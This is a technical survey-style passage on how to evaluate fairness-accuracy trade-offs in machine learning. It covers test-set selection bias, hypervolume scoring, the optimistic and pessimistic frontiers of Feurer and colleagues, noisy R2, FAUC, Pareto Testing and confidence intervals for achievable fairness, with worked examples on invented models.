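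The income test set has about 320,000 people, which gives a rough idea of how often selected models would miss the test Pareto frontier. For two models as similar as those in the earlier example, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.0004. If a cohort's 50 models were spread evenly over one percentage point of accuracy, neighbours would differ by 0.0002, and a split of this size would put them in the wrong order 32% of the time. Misses could therefore be common, but most would involve differences in accuracy of 0.001 or less.

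Differences in violation could be larger. If the smallest racial group makes up 4% of the test set and a fifth of its members have high incomes, the group has 2,560 positive cases. A true positive rate of 0.6 would then have a standard error of about 0.01, and the difference between two similar models would have a standard error of about half that. A miss of this size would be hard to see on a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.6.

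### Does the effect weaken the main finding?

The main finding compares one model, chosen on validation data, with 1,000 models plotted on test data. Nobody selected among the 1,000 before the test, so the plot includes any that scored well on the test set by luck. One of these landing clearly beyond the postprocessing curve would have counted against the finding. Luck on the validation set may also have put a slightly worse model in the place of m′. The finding holds even though both effects work against postprocessing.

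Both effects are small on the census data. Among 1,000 equally good models with the similarity assumed above, the one that scored highest on the income test set would appear about 0.001 more accurate than it is. Choosing m′ on a validation set of the same size would lower expected accuracy by at most about 0.0003.

Cruz and Hardt also drew a separate frontier for each cohort based on gradient boosting, as a line through its Pareto-efficient models. The axes show test results, and the paper describes no validation step for choosing the models on the line, so these are almost certainly test frontiers. That would favor the rival methods, because their models would have been selected using the same test results that the plot reports. Each rival line can include up to 50 models, while the postprocessing curve uses one.

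Some features of the analysis may favour postprocessing. Cruz and Hardt's research group publishes its software as socialfoundations. By default, the group's function that prepares a postprocessing curve for plotting (*Source code for error_parity.pareto_curve*) keeps only the outer envelope of the test results. If similar code produced the paper's figures, the postprocessing curve also benefits from some selection on the test set. The benefit is probably small, because the roughly 39 versions of m′ on the income task all use the same scores and share most of their sampling error.

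The way the package computes the interval matters more, because it makes the band wide. One edge combines the low percentile for accuracy with the high percentile for violation, and the other combines the high percentile for accuracy with the low percentile for violation. As a result, more rivals fall inside the band and count as matched. A rival inside the band could still be reliably better than the postprocessed model, since a paired comparison on the same people is often more precise than an interval around one model. "Dominates or matches" is therefore a weaker result than showing that no rival is better.

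A 95% interval for accuracy on the census income test set extends only about 0.0013 each way. Even if a rival method within that interval were truly better, its advantage would be too small to matter to most users. They would also have to accept a much longer training time, since exponentiated gradient took ten to a hundred times as long as gradient boosting alone.

### Medical survey data

The MEPS task is to predict whether someone will use medical services at least ten times in a year, and the groups are Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and non-White. The dataset has 49,075 people, less than a tenth as many as the smallest census dataset. Cruz and Hardt report that the postprocessed model again matched or dominated all the others, but with wider intervals than on any other dataset.

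On the MEPS test set of 15,675 people, model m* had an accuracy of 0.859, with a 95% interval of about 0.0054 either way, four times as wide as on the income data. Under the same assumption about similarity, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally accurate models would score about 0.0045 above its true accuracy by chance. The MEPS test could therefore miss a real advantage of half a percentage point over m*, and an apparent advantage of that size could be due to chance.

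Testing on a later survey panel is realistic, because anyone who uses a model applies thresholds chosen on past data to new people. But Cruz and Hardt kept no part of the earlier panels for testing, so if a selected model misses the test frontier, we can't tell whether the population changed or the model did well on validation data by chance.

They also suggest that models trained on smaller datasets may produce scores further from the ideal, which would weaken the theoretical case for postprocessing. They left out two popular small datasets: COMPAS, because of problems with how its data were gathered, and German credit, because it has only 1,000 rows, dates from the 1970s and has coding errors. These exclusions were sensible, but as a result the benchmark provides little evidence about small datasets, where selected models are most likely to miss the frontier by a wide margin.

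### Where postprocessing can fail

The theoretical case rests on a 2016 result by Hardt and his co-authors. A Bayes optimal score is the true probability of a positive outcome, given everything known about the person. If a model's scores are close to the Bayes optimal scores in squared error, postprocessing them gives a classifier close to the best possible one under equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting gets close enough on large tables of personal records.

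High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. Cruz and Hardt cite counterexamples by Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in which postprocessing is not optimal for particular predictors and loss functions. As an invented example, suppose positive and negative outcomes are equally common and 90% of people belong to a majority. Model 1 is right about 95% of the majority but 50% of the minority, whatever the outcome, so its accuracy is 90.5%. Model 2 is right about 90% of each group.

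Choosing by accuracy selects model 1, but its predictions for the minority are no better than coin flips. To satisfy equalized odds exactly, its predictions for the majority must be made equally bad, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. Model 2 already satisfies equalized odds with 90% accuracy. A model that combined the information in both would avoid the problem, and flexible algorithms can often learn such a combination from large datasets. This is harder when the minority group is small, and failing to learn the combination barely lowers overall accuracy.

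Postprocessing also requires each person's group label when a decision is made. A lender that doesn't record race, or isn't allowed to use it, can't apply a separate threshold to each racial group. An inprocessing method that needs group labels only during training could still be useful to such a lender, even if it lies inside the postprocessing frontier. The benchmark doesn't test this situation separately.

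The thresholds should also be fitted on data not used in training. A flexible model's scores look more reliable on its training data than on new people, so thresholds that equalise errors on the training data may not do so on other data. Cruz and Hardt used the validation set in their benchmark. The socialfoundations tutorial *Example usage of error-parity with other fairness-constrained classifiers* instead fits the thresholds on training data, with the validation option switched off. Readers who copy it may get a larger violation on test data than they specified.

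### Later work

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) supports group-specific thresholds for a different fairness measure, disparate impact, which compares the groups' rates of positive decisions. On Adult, a census income dataset, applying these thresholds to the probabilities from a logistic regression gave a frontier that clearly dominated the one from PF-SMG, an in-processing method. PF-SMG minimises a prediction loss and an approximate fairness score during training, and some of its solutions may fall short just because these differ from the quantities plotted.

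Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) present a challenge in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*. Their method keeps most of a trained neural network fixed and retrains its final layer to balance accuracy against fairness, with a separate constant for each group. Changing only the constants is the same as setting group-specific thresholds. Retraining the layer's other weights can also change how the model ranks people within a group, which changing thresholds can't do.

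They prove that, if the groups' ROC curves are concave, their method is strictly more accurate at exact equalized odds than randomly flipping a classifier's yes-or-no predictions. Flipping uses less information than thresholding because it ignores the scores. They claim only that their method does better than or comparably to thresholding, which follows because the method includes thresholding as a special case.

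The table compares the two on test data. It gives the averages and spreads, in per cent, that Chai and colleagues report over three runs. CelebA is a collection of face photographs. The gap here is the sum of the differences in true positive and true negative rates, so it isn't comparable with Cruz and Hardt's constraint violation.

| Dataset | Thresholding: accuracy | Thresholding: gap | Retraining: accuracy | Retraining: gap |
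|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 63.62 ± 0.46 | 2.18 ± 0.55 | 63.91 ± 0.53 | 1.04 ± 0.52 |
| Adult | 82.13 ± 1.25 | 2.95 ± 0.75 | 83.47 ± 0.53 | 3.11 ± 0.54 |
| CelebA | 80.84 ± 1.27 | 5.45 ± 0.86 | 81.53 ± 0.77 | 3.04 ± 0.85 |

Retraining has better averages on both measures for COMPAS and CelebA, though the differences in accuracy are about the size of the spread between runs. On Adult, neither method dominates. Chai and colleagues give the same Adult figures for retraining elsewhere for a variant with a separate final layer for each group. The version with a shared layer had an accuracy of 83.36 and a gap of 3.54. They describe an 80–20 split into training and test data, with no validation set, so they may have used test results to choose between the variants.

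Chai and colleagues' results for exact postprocessing show how much the fitting data can matter. It removes the gap on the data used to fit it, but left test gaps of 9.9 points on COMPAS, 10.8 on Adult and 11.8 on CelebA. They had no validation set, so they presumably fitted it on the training data. Cruz and Hardt's relaxed method, fitted on separate data, might have done much better, but Chai and colleagues didn't include it and don't cite the benchmark.

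Chai and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the accuracy that any intervention could achieve with a given network at each level of fairness. They call this limit a Pareto frontier, although it isn't a set of trained models. For equalized odds it is almost flat, which would mean that models could be made fairer with very little loss of accuracy. The calculation assumes that no intervention can be more accurate than ordinary training, either overall or within a group. This may not always hold, because Cruz and Hardt found some interventions with higher test accuracy than gradient boosting alone. Even if it does hold, there may be no model that reaches the limit.

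The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Cruz and Hardt postprocessed the best of 1,000 models on large tables, while Chai and colleagues adjusted one network at a time on smaller tables and on images. To test whether retraining adds anything, one could unprocess the retrained network on validation data and compare its accuracy with the original's. If the retrained network is no more accurate, Cruz and Hardt's findings suggest that postprocessing the original would do just as well.

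## How can a set of models be scored on test data when some have become dominated?

Unprocessing compares interventions using one model each. Many researchers want to compare the whole range of trade-offs that an intervention offers, and some methods aim to produce such a range. For example, *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023) proposes to optimise error and fairness as two separate objectives instead of merging them with a fixed weight. Such a tuning method gives users the models on its validation frontier, called the returned set, from which they pick the one that suits them. Researchers often rank these methods by hypervolume, which reduces each set to a single number.

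### Hypervolume

The hypervolume of a set of models is the area of the accuracy-fairness plane that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than every model on both counts. Let the reference point have accuracy a_ref and violation v_ref. If we list the frontier models from least to most accurate and set a₀ = a_ref, then

hypervolume = Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) × (v_ref − vᵢ).

Each term is the area of a rectangle. The table applies the formula to the validation results of the five invented models, M1 to M5, with a reference accuracy of 0.78 and a reference violation of 0.25.

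| Model | Added accuracy | Distance below reference violation | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.805 − 0.780 = 0.025 | 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 | 0.00475 |
| M2 | 0.815 − 0.805 = 0.010 | 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13 | 0.00130 |
| M1 | 0.820 − 0.815 = 0.005 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| Total | | | 0.00630 |

M4 and M5 add nothing, because other models dominate them on validation data and already cover their area.

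If one frontier dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. But a frontier with a larger hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate the other, and which of the two has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. On test data, M2 alone and M5 alone both have a hypervolume of 0.00432. A reference violation of 0.30 would give M2 the larger hypervolume (0.00612 versus 0.00552), while 0.20 would give M5 the larger one (0.00312 versus 0.00252).

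Some studies calculate the reference point from the observed results. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), which includes fairness among its objectives, sets each coordinate of the reference point to the largest value of that objective that any method produced on the dataset, plus 0.05. It then divides the hypervolume by its largest possible value, which is the area between the reference point and an ideal point with the lowest observed error and no discrimination. This makes scores easier to compare across datasets, but adding one poor method can move the reference point and so change the ranking of the others.

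### Why the usual test score is too high

The simplest way to score a set of models on test data is to evaluate them, discard any that are now dominated, and calculate the hypervolume of the rest. Feurer and colleagues call this the naive solution and raise two objections to it.

The first is overestimation. Someone who wants the highest accuracy would pick M1 on its validation results, but M2 dominates M1 on test data, so the test hypervolume reflects M2's performance instead. This happens even if M1 is kept in the set, because a dominated model adds no area. The score describes users who always avoid models that do badly on test data, which they could do only by looking at the test results.

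The other objection is that test data leaks into the selection. Adding a model can never lower the score, as with the area that Han and colleagues calculate, so a method gains by returning as many models as it can. In the example, the returned set of M1, M2 and M3 has a test hypervolume of 0.00501. Returning all five models would score 0.00583, or 16% more, although nobody with positive weights on accuracy and fairness would choose M4 or M5 based on the validation results.

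Fairness researchers still use this kind of score. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), which compares ways of weighting training rows, takes every model evaluated in a run, finds the frontier of their test results and reports its hypervolume. If all the methods evaluate the same number of models, they all gain from luck on the test set, but a method with many nearly tied models can gain more than one with a few clearly separated models.

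Another option is to report the hypervolume on validation data, as *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) does in its main results, with test results in an appendix. Validation hypervolume is a sensible measure of how well an algorithm searches, but not of how the models will perform on new people.

### Optimistic and pessimistic frontiers

Feurer and colleagues propose to calculate two test frontiers from the returned set R:

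optimistic(R) = { i in R : no j in R dominates i on test data },

pessimistic(R) = { i in R : i dominates no j in R on test data }.

The optimistic frontier excludes every returned model that another returned model dominates, while the pessimistic frontier excludes every returned model that dominates another. A model that neither dominates another returned model nor is dominated by one belongs to both frontiers. The approximation gap is the hypervolume of the optimistic frontier minus that of the pessimistic one.

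In the example, M2 dominates M1 on test data, and M3 is not involved in any dominance within the returned set.

| Models scored | Data | Frontier | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned set | Validation | M1, M2, M3 | 0.00630 |
| All five models | Test | M2, M4, M5 | 0.00583 |
| Returned set, optimistic | Test | M2, M3 | 0.00501 |
| Returned set, pessimistic | Test | M1, M3 | 0.00411 |

The approximation gap is 0.00090. The separate difference of 0.00082 between the second and third rows arose because the method didn't return M4 and M5, which did well on test data.

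Feurer and colleagues use these quantities to compare two tuning methods, A and B, in three ways:

- **Hypervolume difference.** A is better if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than B's optimistic hypervolume.
- **Dominance.** A is better if its pessimistic frontier dominates B's optimistic frontier. This is a stricter test.
- **Approximation gap.** The method with the smaller gap has the more robust returned set.

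According to Feurer and colleagues, a gap of zero means that the Pareto set stays the same from validation to test data, but this is true only within the set of models a method returns. Suppose a method had returned only M2 and M3. Neither dominates the other on test data, so the gap would be zero, even though M3's violation rose from 0.06 to 0.10 and M5, which the method left out, dominates M3. The gap is also zero if two returned models trade places on both metrics. A method that returns a single model always has a gap of zero, however badly that model does.

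The pessimistic hypervolume has the opposite weakness, since one model that does worse on test data than on validation data can lower it sharply. Suppose the returned set also included a model M6 with an accuracy of 0.790 on both splits and a violation of 0.05 on validation data but 0.12 on test data. A change of this size would be unremarkable with 60 minority positives per split. Because M3 dominates M6 on test data, M3 leaves the pessimistic frontier, and the pessimistic hypervolume falls by a third, from 0.00411 to 0.00274. The optimistic hypervolume stays at 0.00501. The method's pessimistic score drops even though users who would never have picked M6 are no worse off.

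Even with both frontiers, a method could improve its scores by returning extra models. If it returned all five models, its optimistic hypervolume would rise to 0.00583 and its pessimistic hypervolume to 0.00467, because M4 would join M1 and M3 on the pessimistic frontier. Requiring the returned set to be a validation frontier prevents this, so a benchmark should calculate that frontier itself instead of accepting whatever models a method supplies.

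### A random forest against a linear model

Feurer and colleagues compared the random forest from their German credit experiment with a linear classifier to see whether the protocol can rank two algorithms. They chose this dataset partly because its small size makes performance vary a lot. It has 1,000 rows, of which only 30% are positive, and all the results come from a single split.

The two objectives were precision and recall, so the experiment involves no fairness measure. Random search drew values for six hyperparameters of each algorithm. One was the training weight on positive cases, which ranged from 1/128 to 128 and moved models between high precision and high recall. The table gives the hypervolumes after 50 to 500 trials, and the last column shows the result of applying the hypervolume-difference rule to them.

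| Trials | Forest: validation | Forest: pessimistic to optimistic | Linear: validation | Linear: pessimistic to optimistic | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5651 to 0.5833 | 0.5804 | 0.5970 to 0.5989 | Linear |
| 100 | 0.6357 | 0.5972 to 0.6128 | 0.5943 | 0.5628 to 0.5798 | Forest |
| 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6060 to 0.6272 | 0.6330 | 0.5860 to 0.5994 | Forest |
| 500 | 0.6563 | 0.5721 to 0.6382 | 0.6340 | 0.5641 to 0.5918 | No verdict |

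The paper's text disagrees with its table at 100 trials. The text says that no statement is possible, but in the table the forest's pessimistic value of 0.5972 is clearly above the linear model's optimistic value of 0.5798. The paper also gives a gap of 0.0009 for the linear model at 50 trials, although the two hypervolumes differ by 0.0019. This second error doesn't affect any verdict.

The validation hypervolume rises with every increase in trials, but the test hypervolume doesn't always. Between 50 and 500 trials, the linear model's validation hypervolume rose by 0.054, while its optimistic test hypervolume fell by 0.007 and its pessimistic one by 0.033.

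Extending the forest's search from 200 to 500 trials raised the optimistic hypervolume and lowered the pessimistic one. The resulting gap of 0.066 is about 10% of the optimistic hypervolume and is larger than the 0.055 that the optimistic hypervolume gained between 50 and 500 trials. Feurer and colleagues argue that with a gap this large, we cannot conclude that tuning improved the algorithm. One or two poor models may be responsible, as with M6, and a longer search has more chances to return one.

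At 500 trials, the forest had higher validation, optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes than the linear model, but the rule gives no verdict because it compares the forest's pessimistic hypervolume with the linear model's optimistic one. That is a demanding standard, and dominance is more demanding still. At 200 trials, the forest wins on hypervolume, but neither algorithm wins by dominance because some of the linear model's solutions were not dominated by any of the forest's.

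A larger concern is that the optimistic and pessimistic values both come from the same 200 test rows, so they aren't confidence limits and don't indicate how much the results would change with different rows. The test set has only about 60 positive cases, so a single case changes recall by 1.7 percentage points. With a reference point of zero precision and zero recall, the forest's hypervolume would fall by at least 0.01 if all its models missed one more positive case. That is more than the forest's pessimistic lead over the linear model at 200 trials, which was 0.0066. A second split could easily have produced different verdicts.

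A fairness gap would make this worse because, if the groups have similar true positive rates, the standard error of the gap between those rates is at least twice that of overall recall. Feurer and colleagues list fairness and predictive performance among their plans for future work, along with more datasets, repeated splits and cross-validation. No published study seems to have applied both frontiers to fairness interventions.

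### Scoring the model that each user would pick

The optimistic and pessimistic frontiers give a range for a set's value, but in practice each user picks one model. Branke models this choice with a metric called noisy R2. It simulates many users with different preferences, each of whom picks the model that looks best to them on the estimated scores, and averages the true value of their picks. In a benchmark, validation results can serve as the estimates and test results as the best available substitute for the true values.

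With the weighted sum of accuracy and fairness as the measure of preference, and higher values better, the metric is

nR2 = (1/m) Σₖ [αₖ a_test(iₖ) + (1 − αₖ) f_test(iₖ)],

where iₖ is the returned model with the highest value of αₖ a_val(i) + (1 − αₖ) f_val(i), and m is the number of users. (Branke writes it for costs, so that lower is better.)

Suppose users' weights on accuracy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Based on the validation results in the five-model example, users with a weight below 0.857 pick M3, those between 0.857 and 0.941 pick M2, and the rest pick M1. The table compares the results they expect from validation with their results on the test data.

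| Users choose from | Using | Scored on | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned set | Validation results | Validation data | 0.8734 |
| Returned set | Validation results | Test data | 0.8527 |
| Returned set | Test results | Test data | 0.8535 |
| All five models | Test results | Test data | 0.8680 |

The second row is noisy R2. Users lose only 0.0008 by choosing among the three returned models without seeing the test results. Most of their disappointment comes from M3, which 86% of them pick. M3 looked fairer on validation data than on test data. The last row is higher mainly because of M5, and part of M5's advantage may be luck on the test set.

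This metric removes the reward for padding the returned set. Adding M4 and M5 does not change the score, because no user with these preferences would pick them on validation results. The metric also counts the harm when two models trade places between validation and test, which the approximation gap does not measure. Branke notes that a method could improve its score by withholding models with very uncertain estimates, since users may pick them and get worse results than they expected.

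The result depends on which preferences the benchmark assumes, and a weighted sum never picks models in non-convex parts of the frontier. Measured violations still overestimate the true ones on average, even for a model picked on validation data. Branke leaves a version for hypervolume to future work.

In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), including Feurer, used both approaches in what they describe as the first thorough evaluation of this kind for machine learning. Their method searches for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, that balance accuracy against the cost of running the model. They tested it on four tasks with three language models, using 300 examples to choose prompts and 500 to test them, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

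For noisy R2, they drew 500 preferences and used the Chebyshev utility, which judges a solution by its largest weighted shortfall and can therefore favour solutions in non-convex parts of the frontier. Their method had the best score in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and model, an established evolutionary algorithm adapted to prompts had the best in 3, and unoptimised prompts had the best in the remaining one.

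Büssing and colleagues also plotted attainment surfaces, which show the trade-offs that a given share of repeated runs achieved. With three runs, the middle surface shows the trade-offs that at least two runs achieved. They warn that these plots use only the optimistic frontier. A narrow band can look like stable performance even when some of the returned solutions are dominated on test data.

### The fairness area under the curve

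A different score comes from the fairness literature itself. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, define a curve for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the TAF curve. For a set of models H and a required fairness f between 0 and 1, it gives the best accuracy available:

TAF(f) = max { accuracy(h) : h in H, fairness(h) ≥ f }.

They add a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer and is therefore perfectly fair, so that the curve has a value at every f. The fairness area under the curve, or FAUC, is a weighted average of its height:

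FAUC = ∫ TAF(f) w(f) df / ∫ w(f) df, for f from 0 to 1.

The weight function w specifies which levels of fairness matter. In their experiments, Little and colleagues counted only fairness of at least 0.8, a threshold from US employment guidelines. They prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, some weight function ranks the curves exactly as a given person would. The theorem doesn't identify that function, and it assumes the curves are known.

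FAUC is closely related to hypervolume. If the constant classifier has an accuracy of 0.78 and w counts all violations up to 0.25 equally, then

FAUC = 0.78 + hypervolume / 0.25,

with the hypervolume measured from the reference point used above. The five-model example has a FAUC of 0.805 on validation data. On test data, it is 0.803 for all five models, 0.800 for the optimistic frontier and 0.796 for the pessimistic one.

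FAUC doesn't solve the problem of selecting models on one split and scoring them on another. The maximum in the TAF curve selects the best models on whatever data is used to compute it. If that data is the test results for every trained model, the score is too high for the same reason the naive hypervolume is. A benchmark could report optimistic and pessimistic versions of FAUC, but Little and colleagues don't propose this, and they acknowledge that they haven't discussed the statistical properties of their framework.

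Their experiments used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for testing, and a quarter for fitting FairStacks, their own method, which builds a weighted combination of many models under a limit on bias. They don't describe using that last quarter to decide which models enter the curve. Each method had 20 settings of its tuning parameter, so every method could gain from luck on the test data, though perhaps not equally.

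They averaged FAUC over ten random splits and reported standard errors. The standard errors show how much the scores vary, but averaging doesn't remove a bias present in every split. The largest version of FairStacks had the highest FAUC on all the tasks. On COMPAS with race as the group, it scored 0.796 and the best competing method scored 0.641, a gap far too large to be explained by luck in model selection. With gender as the group, the scores were 0.633 and 0.621, a gap much smaller than the competitor's standard error of 0.064.

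Xian and colleagues come closer to a sound protocol by scoring only models from the validation frontier. Their curve records the best test accuracy at each level of violation and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Returned models that do badly on test data can still fall below the curve without lowering it, so the area under it is closest to an optimistic hypervolume.

Both curves also assume that a model's fairness is known when somebody chooses it. In the example, someone who needs a violation of at most 0.07 would choose M3 from the validation results and get a test violation of 0.10. On the test curve, the choice would instead be M5, which just meets the limit. Feurer and colleagues cite earlier work on tuning under constraints in which researchers counted a final choice that broke its limit as having an error of 100%. This could be appropriate when a breach makes a model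 unusable. But M3 exceeds the limit by 0.03, and a gap measured on 2,000 people had a standard error of 0.054, so the penalty could treat ordinary sampling error as a complete failure.

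## What can be guaranteed about a selected model or about the frontier?

Researchers who hold back some data for a hypothesis test can make it unlikely that the selected model will break a fairness limit as M3 did, whereas a score can show such a breach only afterwards. Other statistical methods estimate the frontier of best achievable trade-offs or check whether a given model falls short of it.

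### Testing candidates against a limit

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain how to choose settings by testing each one. Let L be a candidate's true average loss, such as its error rate, and let r be the highest loss that the user will accept. The test starts from the hypothesis that the candidate is unacceptable, L > r, and the candidate passes only if the data make this implausible. If each person's loss lies between 0 and 1 and the average over n people is L̂, a valid p-value is

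p = exp(−2n × max(r − L̂, 0)²).

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to differ from its expected value. A candidate passes if p ≤ δ, where δ is now the failure probability the user tolerates. An unacceptable candidate then passes with probability at most δ.

*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a 5% limit on the error rate, 5,000 people and δ = 0.1. A measured error rate of 3.4% gives p = exp(−2 × 5,000 × 0.016²) ≈ 0.08, which is below δ, so the candidate passes. At 3.6%, p is 0.14 and the candidate fails. The cutoff is about 3.5%, well below the limit, partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1. An exact binomial calculation, which works for losses that are always 0 or 1, would raise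 the cutoff to about 4.6%.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that an unacceptable one passes by chance. If 50 unacceptable candidates each have a 1% chance of passing and their results are independent, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one passes. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by requiring p ≤ δ/K for each of K candidates. In the error-rate example, testing 50 candidates would lower the Hoeffding cutoff from 3.5% to 2.5%. The correction is valid however the candidates' errors are related, but it is stricter than necessary when candidates make similar mistakes, as those in a cohort usually do.

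Fairness limits are harder to verify. In the earlier split of 2,000 people, a gap in true positive rates had a standard error of 0.054. With a limit of 0.10 and δ = 0.1, the normal approximation requires a measured gap below 0.10 − 1.28 × 0.054, or about 0.03. A model with a true gap of zero would pass only 42% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates, no model could pass, even with a measured gap of zero.

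Equalized odds sets several such limits. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that the largest of the p-values for the separate limits is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the candidate breaks at least one limit. If the candidate breaks a limit, the largest p-value can be small only when the p-value for that limit is small too. A candidate therefore has to pass the test for every limit, but the user doesn't need to correct for the number of limits.

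### Pareto Testing

Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in earlier work, avoids dividing δ among the candidates. It uses two separate parts of the data, neither of which played any part in training:

1. On the first part, measure every candidate on all the objectives and find the frontier.
2. Still on the first part, calculate a p-value for each frontier model and list the models from the smallest p-value to the largest.
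3. On the second part, calculate new p-values in that order. Certify each model with p ≤ δ, and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Choose any certified model, for example the most accurate.

The stopping rule lets each test use the whole of δ. The procedure can certify an unacceptable model only if the first unacceptable model on the list passes its test, since otherwise testing stops there or earlier. That model passes with probability at most δ. This argument works only if the order of the list doesn't depend on the second part of the data, which is why the data must be split.

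The invented models M1, M2 and M3, which formed the validation frontier, can illustrate the procedure. Suppose their validation results are the first part, and their second set of results comes from 20,000 people held back for these tests, not from the final test set. The violation is a gap in true positive rates with a standard error of 0.017, the limit is 0.15, and δ = 0.1.

| Order | Model | Violation, first part | Violation, second part | p-value | Result |
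|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.002 | Passes |
| 2 | M2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Fails, testing stops |
| 3 | M1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | None | Not tested |

The user gets M3, which has an accuracy of 0.803 on the second part, although M2 has 0.816 and may well meet the limit. If M2's true violation is 0.13, a test of this size would pass it only about 45% of the time. A cautious test can reject models that meet the limit, and it does so more often with less data.

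M5 is missing from the list because M3 dominated it on the first part, although M5 dominates M3 on the second. The procedure has therefore certified a model that another candidate may truly dominate, without breaking its guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone say explicitly that the guarantee doesn't claim the selected setting is optimal. It says only that

P(true loss of the selected model ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ,

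where the probability is over repeated draws of the data used for selection. Pareto Testing looks for its candidates on an ordinary validation frontier, so it inherits that frontier's mistakes.

The guarantee also assumes that the people in the second part come from the population where the model will be used, so it would not cover the later survey panel in Cruz and Hardt's medical data. A model that meets the limit in that population can still exceed it on a particular test set. The guarantee also doesn't cover objectives that the user didn't test. Farzaneh and Simeone studied a scheduler for a wireless network in which two classes of users each had a limit on delay. When they tested only one class's limit, the selected setting exceeded the other class's limit in 83% or 87% of 100 runs, depending on which limit they tested.

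Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues point out that Pareto Testing can spend much of its search on models that are no use. Some are so far over the limit that they will fail, and others so far under it that they give up too much on the other objective. In their 2023 paper, they direct the search towards settings whose validation loss is close to the highest value that could pass. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to propose the next setting.

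In their fairness experiment on the Adult income data, they varied the weight on a penalty for the gap in positive decisions between men and women. Among the models that met a limit on the error rate, they chose the one with the smallest gap. Across this and three other applications, with 50 random splits into calibration and test data, their search did better than the alternatives in almost all cases. But the guarantee in the fairness experiment covers only the error rate. Because they selected for a small gap, the chosen model's true gap could still be larger than it looks. A user who needs a guarantee on fairness has to limit the gap instead and let accuracy vary.

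### Refusing a candidate

If no setting passes, the procedure returns nothing. FRG, a training method introduced in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), can also return nothing. It turns each person's record into a representation, a list of numbers that other people can use for their own predictions. FRG is meant to keep the demographic parity gap of any prediction model that uses these representations at or below a chosen limit ε, even if the model is designed to discriminate.

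FRG uses the first part of the data to train one candidate representation and an adversary that predicts people's group from their representations. It then applies the adversary to the second part and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap in the adversary's positive predictions. If the limit is at most ε, FRG returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

The adversary stands in for every possible prediction model. For a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ and two groups coded as S = 0 and S = 1,

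demographic parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S).

This follows because the covariance equals the signed gap times P(S = 1) × P(S = 0), which is the variance of S. This variance doesn't depend on the predictions, so the model with the largest gap is the one whose predictions vary most closely with group membership.

FRG tests only one candidate, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. But its guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which FRG only approximates in practice. A weak adversary would make the representation look fairer than it is. Luo and colleagues considered upper bounds that don't need an adversary, but found them too loose to be practical. In their experiments on three datasets, FRG kept unfairness within the limit as often as guaranteed. Each of six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less well than FRG.

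A method that always refused to return a solution would never break a limit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also measure how often FRG returns a solution. A benchmark that includes such a method needs to report both how often it breaks the limit and how often it returns a solution.

### Confidence intervals for the achievable trade-off

None of these tests shows how much better a model could have been. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate this for a class of models H, such as neural networks of a certain design. They define the best trade-off as

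τ(ψ) = min { violation(h) : h in H, accuracy(h) ≥ ψ },

with both quantities measured over the whole population. It is the lowest violation that any model in the class can achieve with an accuracy of at least ψ.

They illustrate the need for intervals with a single trained model on COMPAS. They evaluated it on two samples of test data and got two trade-off curves, one of which looked clearly worse at accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. Someone who thought the curves came from two methods would have wrongly concluded that one method was better in that range.

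An upper limit for τ is easy to get, because any trained model's own trade-off is achievable. Suppose that a model has a measured accuracy of 0.80 and a measured violation of 0.10 on 2,000 people who weren't in its training data. With the standard errors from the earlier example, its accuracy is at least 0.78 and its violation is at most 0.21, each with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, and when they do, τ(0.78) is at most 0.21. This limit is valid even if the model is badly trained, although it will then be higher than necessary.

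A lower limit is harder, because a model with a violation of 0.10 doesn't rule out a better one. Taufiq and colleagues write the lower limit as

lower confidence limit of violation(h) − Δ(h),

where Δ(h) is the amount by which h's violation exceeds the best achievable at the same accuracy. Nobody knows Δ(h). They estimate it by training a few more models, usually two, and taking the largest margin by which any of them beats the original. They also prove that Δ(h) becomes negligible with enough training data, under assumptions about the training. With limited data, the lower limit is an informed guess.

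Training one network that takes the weight on the fairness penalty as an extra input avoids training a separate model for each trade-off. This took about 105 minutes, while most of the competing methods needed 40 models at around 100 minutes each. The user also has to hold back data for calculating the intervals, and the main experiments used 10% of each dataset for this.

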